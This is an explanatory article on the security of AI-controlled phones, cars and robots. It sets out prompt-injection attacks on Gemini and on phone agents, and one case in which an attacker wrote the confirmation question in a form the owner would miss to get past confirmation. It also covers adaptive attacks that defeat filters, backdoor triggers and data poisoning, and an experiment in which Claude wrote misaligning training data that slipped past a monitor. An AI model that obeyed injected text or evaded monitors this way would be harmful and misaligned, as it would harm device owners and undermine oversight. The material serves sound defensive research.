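# Security of AI-controlled devices: compromised models, cascading harm and ways to verify model integrity

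## Devices run by learned models, and the security problem they raise

The security of AI-controlled devices is the part of computer security that deals with phones, cars, robots and household equipment whose behaviour depends on a learned model, meaning software trained on examples. Such a device passes speech, text or camera images to the model and acts on the model's output. Anyone who can change the model or its input can therefore change what the device does, often without touching the device's ordinary software. Researchers study how intruders do this and how far the damage can spread. They also look for ways to check that the model on a device is the one its maker intended, which has proved difficult.

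### One request, followed through a phone

Android Developers' guide *Android Computer Control* describes the part of Android that lets an assistant operate other apps. In one of its examples, a phone owner asks for a ride to the airport. Only an assistant that the phone's maker installed can operate other apps, and it needs a special system permission. The assistant requests a session from Android, naming up to six apps it will use. Android shows the owner a dialog, and if the owner agrees, the ride app opens on a virtual screen in the background.

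The assistant then works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, the model uses it to choose the next action, and the assistant carries out that action by tapping, swiping or typing. It can hand control back to the owner for decisions the owner should make, such as whether to make a payment.

Google's Gemini assistant already does this on devices that are on sale. In *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) had it order food through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini exited a dark-mode settings screen that was in the way, found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion size, added the order to the cart and stopped for Siddiqui to pay. Zomato's programmers did not need to prepare the app for this, because Gemini uses screenshots to navigate.

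A model that takes actions like these as well as producing text is an agent. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, describes agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Agents vary widely in how much the model decides. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed nine phone agents and found two ways of choosing actions. Either the model only works out what the owner wants and a hand-written script does the rest, or the model picks each step from what is on the screen. Eight of the nine agents mixed the two, and phone makers' own assistants leaned towards scripts because scripts are predictable. Scripts also limit the harm from a captured model, because the intruder can only choose among them. An intruder who captures a model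 that picks every tap can do nearly anything the apps allow.

The model may run on the phone or elsewhere. AutoGLM, an agent from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, sends its work to a cloud model, which runs in a data centre, and performs the resulting taps on the phone. An on-device model sits in the phone's own storage and memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on such models, gives the reasons for moving them onto devices: private data stays on the device, answers come faster, and the device uses less of the network. The on-device model has to be smaller, and is usually one that its maker trained on large machines and then compressed. The location also affects security, because an intruder who controls the phone can get at an on-device model's file. An inspector can also examine that file, whereas nobody can examine a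 cloud model's file from the phone.

### Where an intruder can interfere

The request for a ride passes through several hands, and an intruder could step in at most of them.

The security problem starts with the model's input. The screenshots contain text written by strangers, such as a driver's message or an advertisement, and the model reads this text along with the owner's request. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the phone's software, only a way to put text where the model will read it.

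The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training, often billions of them. An intruder could also attack the model itself by tampering with the training data, altering the finished model file before it reaches the phone, or overwriting the file on the phone. If the model runs in the cloud, someone inside the data centre could substitute another model, and the phone would still receive plausible answers. The most valuable thing an intruder could plant is a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen input pattern, called the trigger, appears. An assistant with a backdoor might book rides correctly for a year, then misbehave when a certain phrase appears on the screen.

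There is also a brief gap between the model's decision and the click. Many agents click on a position on the screen, so a window that pops up there after the model has decided will receive the click instead.

The operating system then has to open the right app. Wu and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious app takes the same internal name as a genuine one, so that an agent going by the name alone opens the impostor. Google's defence uses a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key approved a particular file. A developer computes a hash of the app, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. A phone can use the matching public key, which comes in a certificate, to check the signature but not to forge one. Siddiqui found that Google sends phones a list of the apps Gemini may operate, which pairs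 each app's name with its signing certificate. An impostor that copies the name still cannot produce the developer's signature.

That check covers the ride app, though. It leaves open which model is doing the tapping.

How much this matters depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can reach. Wu and colleagues assumed a fairly weak intruder who has got a harmless-looking app onto the phone, has no administrator rights, and may have persuaded the owner to let the app draw over other apps. They identified 11 attack surfaces, or places where such an intruder could interfere, and tested the nine agents against them. Every agent was vulnerable to some of the attacks, and the worst were vulnerable to eight. The study did not alter any model's parameters, so an agent hardened against all 11 could still be running a model that had been tampered with.

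The last stage is the effect, where a manufacturer can limit the damage regardless of what went wrong earlier. In *Android’s Agentic Future*, Google promises that Gemini will work only in apps the owner allows, that it is designed to ask before making purchases, and that a notification the owner cannot dismiss will show when it is running. Google also says it is building new safeguards against prompt injection. These limits are sensible, and they do not depend on correctly identifying the cause. However, asking before purchases protects only money, and a phone can do much harm to its owner without spending any. For example, it could send a damaging message to a colleague, and messaging a colleague is the task Wu and colleagues use to illustrate a phone agent.

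### Changed programs and changed models

Suppose someone tampers with the ride app's ordinary code and deletes the line that makes it ask the owner about any fare above a limit. An engineer who compares the old and new source code sees the missing line and knows what it did. Even without the source code, a patient analyst can work out what changed, because the shipped program consists of processor instructions with published meanings.

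Parameters give an analyst much less. The basic unit of a neural network, the kind of model in these assistants, multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, and the w's and b are parameters. If a car's whole braking model were one such unit, with x₁ the speed and x₂ the distance to an obstacle, the effect of halving w₂ would be easy to predict. In a large model, the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, through many layers, and the quantities in between have no labels. No one chose the value of any individual parameter for a reason, because training adjusted them all repeatedly until the outputs were right. An engineer who discovers that one parameter has gone from 0.0132 to 0.0129 therefore knows that the file has changed, but knows almost nothing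 about what the device will now do.

Running a model and watching its behavior gives only limited assurance that it is safe. Wu and colleagues contrast ordinary components, which behave the same way each time once engineers have verified them, with agents, which make probabilistic decisions and start from loosely worded requests. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, described a related difficulty. Engineers define the correctness of traditional software against a machine they know completely, while an AI system, especially a robot, works in surroundings its designers know only in part. Testers therefore cannot check every situation, and they will miss a backdoor that activates only in a situation they did not test.

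Model integrity means that the model running is the one its maker approved, unaltered. Engineers can check this by comparing the model file's hash with that of the approved version. A model with four billion parameters at two bytes each fills eight gigabytes. A common kind of hash reduces that to 32 bytes, and if a single bit of the file changes, the hash no longer matches.

An integrity check shows only whether the model file on a device is the one its maker approved. If the hashes differ, the engineer knows that the files differ, but not whether the difference is harmful. Routine updates change the hash, as does compressing a model to fit a phone, so the maker has to approve and hash every version it ships. If the hashes match, the device has the approved file, but that file may still be harmful. If someone planted a backdoor during training and the maker never noticed, the maker will sign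 the file with the backdoor inside, and every later check will pass.

### How the concern arose

Researchers were worrying about compromised phones before phones had AI agents on them. The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Tom Mitchell, chair of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, while looking into the social effects of AI. In *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, he gives the example of a virus on a mobile device. Because phones carry so many sensors and stored logins, a sophisticated virus could make, block or record calls and emails, move money, record sound and video, and track the owner's location. It could also combine these abilities. For example, it might impersonate the owner by email and then prevent anyone from reaching the owner, who would have no way to put things right.

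Mitchell was describing ordinary viruses, not altered models. He considered very advanced AI a less serious problem than viruses, and probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He reasoned that unscrupulous people gain from writing viruses, while researchers have little to gain from building an AI that threatens society.

For devices, that argument now supports the opposite conclusion. Mitchell's 2014 virus had to gain access to the mail, calls and payment apps itself. A 2026 assistant already has much of that access because the owner granted it, and an intruder who takes over the assistant gets all the access it has. Anyone with a motive to write Mitchell's virus has the same motive to take over an assistant.

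Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, raised a similar worry two months after Mitchell. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, he spoke of malware that could imitate users on banking websites, and of military drones that would follow whatever rules their captors chose. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) warned in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that adversaries could alter a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data, or the preferences and trade-offs stored in its utility model, the component that records how much the system values each outcome. The warning is one sentence in a three-page opinion article, with no experiment behind it, but it describes the modern form of the problem, an attack that leaves the code unchanged.

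In August 2015, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked two researchers whether there was security research that nobody was funding because it did not matter yet, but that might take decades to do and would matter once AI was far more capable.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected security to depend less on strict rules and more on habits that an AI system had learned. Attackers would then find an equivalent of social engineering, in which they trick people into giving them access, and defenders would struggle to spot such weaknesses beforehand. Prompt injection fits this description well. Eckersley also noted that engineers already go to extraordinary lengths to gain confidence in aircraft autopilots, which are fairly simple software. He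 thought it an open question whether the work of checking one learned system would carry over to the next. Developers might need months before deployment if it did, and years if it didn't. He also mentioned the need for hardware backups and the risk of monocultures, in which one break-in compromises every identical system.

The other researcher was Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*, he expressed some doubts about how much formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its requirements) could cover, and gave the example of a hacked fleet of self-driving cars. A hacker who seizes a fleet can ordinarily send every car the same command. With an AI system directing them, the cars could coordinate different actions and do more harm. The attacker uses the AI as a tool in this example,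 whereas Eckersley described the AI as the target.

All of this was informed opinion, unsupported by measurements. The main change since then is the number of devices it applies to. In March 2026, Gemini gained the ability to operate six other apps, including Uber and Lyft. By 12 November, Siddiqui counted 114 on the list for the stable version of Android, though some, such as Microsoft Word, did not work with it yet. Where apps provide a direct connection, Gemini could already handle calendars, notes and to-do lists on phones from several makers, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). In August, Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini can adjust system settings on any Pixel running Android 17* that it can also propose changes to a phone's system settings and make several with a single tap.

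Tsiatsikas and colleagues list models that run on board cars to detect vehicles and pedestrians, count passengers and sense damage or other anomalies in the road. A braking system that relies on a detection model will not stop for a pedestrian the model misses, even though the model does not control the brakes itself. Some robots are controlled more directly, by a single model that turns a camera image and an instruction into arm movements.

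Security practice has not caught up with devices run by learned models. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NIST asked for advice on securing agents, respondents widely agreed that the established principles still hold but need adapting. Research on on-device models is uneven. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft of the maker's intellectual property, as did half of the proposed defences. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make the model go wrong, but the review found no papers on defending against them.

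## Taking over a device through the text and images its model reads

Researchers have repeatedly used prompt injection to take over assistants that people really use, and checking the model's integrity does nothing to stop it.

### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a phone's owner asks Gemini to read out new messages, the sequence contains Google's standing instructions, the owner's request and whatever the senders wrote. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

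*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately. A language model has no separate input for data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar flaw in older telephone networks. Voices and control signals shared a channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the network, until a new standard in the 1980s gave the commands their own channel.

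Developers try to make up for the missing separation by labelling each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool (which covers web pages and messages). They also train the model to rank the user's wishes above anything a tool returns. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of a text mostly from how it sounds. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which source the model attributes a text to. In one test, they labelled a whole conversation as the user's, but the probes still rated passages in the style of the model's own private reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user.

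This confusion predicts which attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most. There is also good evidence that style is the cause. When Ye and colleagues forged reasoning to justify harmful requests, models complied 61% of the time, compared with 10% when the same arguments were reworded to remove the characteristic style.

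These attacks don't alter the model's parameters, so the model file still has the same hash as the file its maker approved, and the maker's signature still verifies. An attestation, which is a signed report from trusted hardware of what a machine has loaded, would correctly identify the approved model even while that model was following an attacker's instructions.

### Calendar invitations and notifications that steered Gemini

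*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how a calendar invitation made Gemini operate equipment in a home. The researchers put instructions in the invitation's title. When the owner asked Gemini about upcoming events, the part of Gemini that handles the calendar read the title and passed it to the central model. Google had barred the calendar part from starting other parts of Gemini directly, so the researchers wrote the instructions to make the central model wait until the owner said thank you. When the owner did, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

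The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks of this kind on their own accounts, including deleting appointments and streaming the owner's video through Zoom. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, on a scale adapted from a car-security standard. The ratings reflect how bad the outcomes would be and how easy the attacks are to attempt, not how often they succeed. The study's evidence is a set of recorded demonstrations. Google responded by adding confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and using classifiers that look for injected instructions.

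Yair then tested whether the new defences held. *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published in June 2026 by SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, describes attacks through Android notifications. Gemini can read notifications aloud, so anyone who could make one appear, through a WhatsApp, Slack or text message, could add text to its input. The owner didn't need to have installed anything malicious.

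The earlier trick of leaving an instruction for later now failed every time. But if Gemini asked whether to open the window and the owner said yes, the window opened. Yair inferred that Google's check compared the owner's reply with Gemini's last message. So he made Gemini ask the real question in a form the owner would miss, such as a foreign language or on-screen text that the voice did not read out. Gemini then asked a harmless question in English, and the owner's "yes" to it authorised the action in the real question.

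With this method, Yair could again control the windows, boiler and lights, and make the phone join a Zoom meeting with its camera on. Even without it, an attacker could make Gemini announce invented messages from the owner's real contacts, which is a serious risk for someone driving who can't look at the screen. Gemini also saved a false fact in its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the owner's recent messages, and both lasted beyond the conversation. The memory belongs to the owner's Google account, so it would affect Gemini on a tablet or smart speaker too. An inspector could verify every model involved and find nothing wrong, because the change is in notes that the model reads later.

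SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier blocked the attacks. Owners had nothing to install, because Google made the change on its servers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the only control owners have is to stop Gemini from reading notifications altogether, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research. Google improved the filter but left the design unchanged. SafeBreach argues that an attacker will only need to look legitimate enough to pass the filter, and the fact that it defeated the 2025 defences is decent support for that view. Other researchers have written messages that copy themselves from one assistant to another.

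### Text on the screen that the owner cannot see

Agents that work from screenshots also take in things a person would miss. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source phone agents in July. The agents run on a computer and control the phone through a connection meant for software developers, so they have weaker protection than an assistant built into Android. The researchers assumed that the attacker had a malicious app on the phone, without administrator rights, and could not modify Android, the agent or the model.

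In the best-known of their seven attacks, the app covers the screen with text at 2% opacity, which people cannot see. Six models each read it correctly in 18 to 20 of 20 trials. The text was a harmless phrase and success meant reading it, so the test did not measure how often agents obey hidden commands. The researchers wanted to know whether hidden text reaches the model, and left the wording of persuasive instructions to others.

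Tests also show that agents can follow instructions injected into what they read. In one demonstration, the owner asked AppAgent to send a message to a friend. Faint text on the screen caused it to wait before taking its next screenshot, which gave the malicious app time to alter that screenshot. AppAgent then followed the instructions in the altered image and typed the attacker's text, part of which the attached computer ran as a command because of a programming flaw. In another test, injected text made four of the five agents launch a program on the computer in 20 of 20 trials, though this count is not specific to faint text. All five agents also tried to enter login details into a fake login screen in every trial.

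Some of these vulnerabilities are easy to fix. One agent, MobA, sends screenshots straight to the computer without saving them on the phone, so there is no file to tamper with. Raising a screenshot's contrast makes some faint text visible or washes it out. Text behind a phone's rounded corners is harder to defend against because it appears in the screenshot but not on the phone's visible screen. The agent can mask the corners, which the researchers consider a workaround.

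Attacks can also work without the malicious app. *MobileProbe* (2026) notes that Android's separation of apps largely prevents outsiders from hiding code in another app's screen, so the practical route on phones is ordinary content from strangers. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this with posts, listings and similar material in 1,111 cases. All five agents were vulnerable, and the model mattered less than the app and the attacker's aim. Attacks succeeded at least 30% of the time in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, and less often in chat and media apps such as WhatsApp and TikTok. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), another set of Android tests, attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time against a specialised phone agent with no added safety instructions. These rates are probably a better guide to everyday risk than the near-perfect attack success rates in the July study, but they are still far too high for an agent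 that can spend money.

Agents that read text instead of pixels have a related weakness. Android supplies a written description of each screen for people who use screen readers, and an app can put words in that description that it never displays. *Not an A11y* (2026) found that also giving the agent a screenshot did not fully protect it.

### Training models to resist

The most direct defence is to train the model on examples of injected instructions until it learns to ignore them. Google reports that such training significantly improved the resistance of its Gemini 2.5 models. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the legitimate response over the hijacked one, reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10%, including attacks that were not in the training data, according to *PerceptFence* (2026). This training happens before release, so it doesn't slow the device down or interrupt its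 owner.

A defense trained on example attacks fails against attacks that differ from those examples in certain ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines text written like a user's request with an imitation of the formatting that marks the start of a user's message. In five simulated settings, including a home's climate controls, it worked more than 95% of the time on every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). In a set of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's requests 29.7% of the time when they were injected and 28.6% of the time when they came from the user. It apparently refused requests based on their content, regardless of who sent them.

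These tests favored the attacker, since a well-written app could strip out the imitation formatting before the model sees it. The explanation is more worrying than the rates. In a simplified training experiment, teaching a model to ignore suspicious wording made it rely more on formatting, and so easier to fool with formatting. Edelman and colleagues then trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist deceptive wording, but it could still be fooled by deceptive formatting.

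A developer who can't retrain the model can easily add a warning to its instructions, but this seems to achieve almost nothing. The best warning in *MobileInject* (2026) reduced attack success on phone agents from 83% to 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case the warned agent refused the attack but then also failed the owner's task. In a small study, *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), labelling untrusted text as tool output did no better and often made matters worse.

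### Filtering what the model reads and does

A filter is a separate program that inspects the agent's input or proposed action and flags suspected attacks. Many filters do well against a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewording until something gets through. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

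The researchers built copies of ten websites and added pop-ups with innocent wording, such as a notice that the session had expired. Clicking the button either downloaded a file or opened a page that asked for a login or a permission. The adapting attacker knew how the defence worked and had up to ten tries at each page, with a language model rewriting the pop-up after each failure. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent that sees only screenshots did what the attacker wanted.

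| Defence | Fixed pop-ups | Pop-ups adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| Warning in the agent's instructions (VPI-Bench wording) | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Worked examples of spotting attacks | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, a model that classifies pages as malicious or benign | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which checks the screenshot's appearance and wording | 24.3% | 78.3% |
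| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Averaged over all ten defences, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, the same rate as the fixed pop-ups with no defence. SnapGuard's good score on the fixed pop-ups was partly luck, because nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity, which an attacker who controls part of the page can change.

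The agent in these tests ran on a fairly small open model. A stronger model might resist the attacks better, but the same pages also worked on agents built on two other models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already shown the general result in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where they broke 12 defences, mostly by adapting their attacks to each one.

Tightening a filter produces false alarms. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained the WARD-2B filter on their own attack pages, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. But the retrained filter also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 77% for agents that also read the page's underlying code, so an owner would soon switch it off. The 0% was also measured on fixed pop-ups, before any attacker had adapted to the retrained filter.

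Examining the model's internal activity may work better. Edelman and colleagues used probes of this activity to detect when a model mistakes text from a tool for the user's. The probes separated clean text from forged user messages almost perfectly, with little extra computation and fewer false alarms than earlier methods. Running them requires access to the model's internal activity, which often only its maker has. Attackers have already evaded a related kind of detector, so the probes also need testing against attacks designed to evade them before anyone relies on them.

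### Asking the owner to confirm

Asking the owner to confirm actions is appealing because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Beyond the payment step, Gemini may leave passwords to the owner, and it aims to ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. On the same page, Google warns that these safeguards do not guarantee protection. It calls monitoring the most important precaution and holds the owner responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

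Gemini works in the background, and people delegate tasks such as booking a ride to save attention. An owner who has to watch every step loses that benefit.

The SafeBreach attack defeated user confirmation because Gemini wrote the confirmation question, and the attacker controlled what it wrote. Zhang, Xie and colleagues identify a second weakness. The model often also decides whether an action is sensitive enough to require confirmation, based on a screen the attacker has altered. They recommend having the action itself trigger the question.

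This is practical for a named command such as "open the window", because ordinary software can recognise the command and display a fixed question. It is much harder for an agent that taps the screen, because a tap at a given point might log the owner in, delete a photo or pay a bill, depending on what is there. The software has to work out what the tap would do before it can ask a useful question.

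### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

The strongest defences are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled, and they limit what a fooled model can change. Researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich introduced the best known, CaMeL, in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it in detail. CaMeL uses two models. The first, the planner, receives only the owner's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted material and can only fill in values that the plan requires. Ordinary software carries out the plan.

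Suppose the owner asks for a ride to the hotel named in an email. The planner writes the steps: find the email, extract the address, enter it in the ride app. If the email contains a hidden instruction to open the windows, they stay closed, because the plan has no such step and the model that read the instruction cannot add one. The attacker could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and checks the tags against a policy before each action.

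This protection doesn't depend on predicting how an attack will be worded, but it does restrict what the assistant can do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that someone has to write the policy for each task. The design also can't handle a request such as "do whatever the plumber's message asks", because the plan depends on text the planner must not see. *APEX* (2026) makes this objection to separation designs in general.

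David C favours a simpler rule, from an online discussion between two developers, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it is processing that party's text. An assistant reading a stranger's message would lose the ability to open windows, whatever permissions the operating system had given it. The owner would lose some convenience, since the assistant could no longer read a message and act on it in one step.

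CaMeL is hard to apply to agents that work from screenshots, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's earlier text-based tasks. On a standard set of desktop computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. That is a large loss for a consumer product, though some smaller open models did better with the plans than without them.

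An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. As countermeasures, they tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first. They then devised an attack aimed at the weakness of each. The attacker is confined to steps the planner wrote, so the damage depends on how much harm those steps can do when given false information. A plan that only orders lunch could lead to a wrong click or a wrong address, while one that includes a bank transfer allows much more harm.

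## Corrupting a model before it reaches the device

Prompt injection works on an unaltered model. An attacker can also corrupt the model itself, at any point between the collection of its training data and its installation on a device.

### The route from training data to the device

A company that wants to sell a household robot that follows spoken requests will probably start from a model somebody else has published, because training a large model from scratch is very expensive. Many people will already have handled the published model by then.

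The model's developer first collects text, much of it from the public web, where anyone who can publish or edit a page can add to it. The developer then trains the model on its own machines. To interfere with the training, an attacker has to be an insider or break in. *Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists stolen logins, badly configured systems and weak isolation among the ways in.

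Next the developer fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant or fit it to a particular job. Developers often get these examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could work for one of them, as Souly, Rando and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

Engineers usually have to convert the finished model before a device can run it, changing the file's format and often storing each parameter less precisely to save space. Whoever controls the conversion software could also tamper with the model. Comparing the converted file's hash with the original's wouldn't reveal this, because conversion always changes the hash. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel published by the security company Trend Micro, lists conversion among the points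 where a backdoor can enter.

The model then goes to a public repository, a website where people share models. Many of the models on Hugging Face, the best-known repository, are altered versions of someone else's. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has edited the parameters to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Anyone who compares such a model with the original expects to find differences, so a backdoor added along with the advertised change would not stand out.

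Finally, the robot company downloads a model, fine-tunes it on recordings of its robot at work and packages it into a software update. The last chance to alter the model before it ships is through the company's staff or computers.

### How a model learns a trigger

Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data to change what the model learns. Research on using it to create backdoors goes back to BadNets, a 2017 experiment. According to Verma and Patel, the experiment's image classifier, a model that names what is in a picture, misread stop signs when a yellow square was present.

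The poisoned training set for such a model contains correctly labelled ordinary stop signs and some mislabelled ones with a yellow square. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, measured against these labels, across the whole set. The square distinguishes the mislabelled signs from the others, so the model makes the fewest errors if it gives the wrong label whenever a stop sign has the square.

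The formula for a single unit shows why a poisoned model can stay accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the input x₃ is 1 when the square is present and 0 when it is not. The unit adds w₃x₃ to its sum. Training on poisoned examples increases w₃, but in a picture without the square, w₃x₃ is 0 however large w₃ is. A real network has to learn to detect the square in its earlier layers and does so imperfectly, but the planted behaviour still has very little effect until the trigger appears. An engineer who tests the model on thousands of ordinary road signs will therefore see the accuracy they expected.

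Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, measured this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a white patch in one corner, meant to make the network answer 7. The researchers poisoned only the digits 0 to 4, and on those the patch almost always produced a 7. In the most successful version, the patch also worked on 60.5% of the unpoisoned digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3% of test digits as 7.

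### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier work, an attacker would need to poison 260 million tokens to corrupt a model trained on 260 billion.

Souly and colleagues tested whether larger models take more documents to poison by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

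The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage during fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the total from 1,000 training examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

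One person could plausibly publish 250 web pages. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

It is much less clear that a backdoor planted this way would reach a product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and an attacker who wanted a phone agent to pay the wrong person in one particular app might need many more examples. These experiments did not measure how many.

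### Screening the training data

A developer can screen training data and throw out anything suspicious. This will catch careless attackers, but two experiments from autumn 2026 suggest that careful attackers could get past the screening.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses on its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

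The researchers deliberately designed the test to favour Claude. Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker usually could not do, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result shows that harmful data can pass a good monitor, but it gives little idea of how often an outside attacker would succeed in producing such data.

Clarke and colleagues found that the effect of a poisoned example can depend on the rest of the training data, a problem that a better monitor might not solve. They instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model's output can carry traces of its instructions even when the subject is unrelated, and that another copy of the same model can pick up those traces.

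A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then created the backdoor by adding 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy now answered users called Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the data does not show which of them goes with German. The task is a much larger part of each example than the name, so training tends to link German with the task, and the link disappears in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model:

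L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, P is the number of poisoned examples, and N is the number of clean ones. The similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks is q, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises L to about 0.76. If the added data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the formula isn't confirmed by 0.76 being close to the measured 72%. But the formula is consistent with another of their results, in which replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data brought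 the German answers back to zero.

The same thing happened with more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. After training on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, not much above the original model's 4.3%. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

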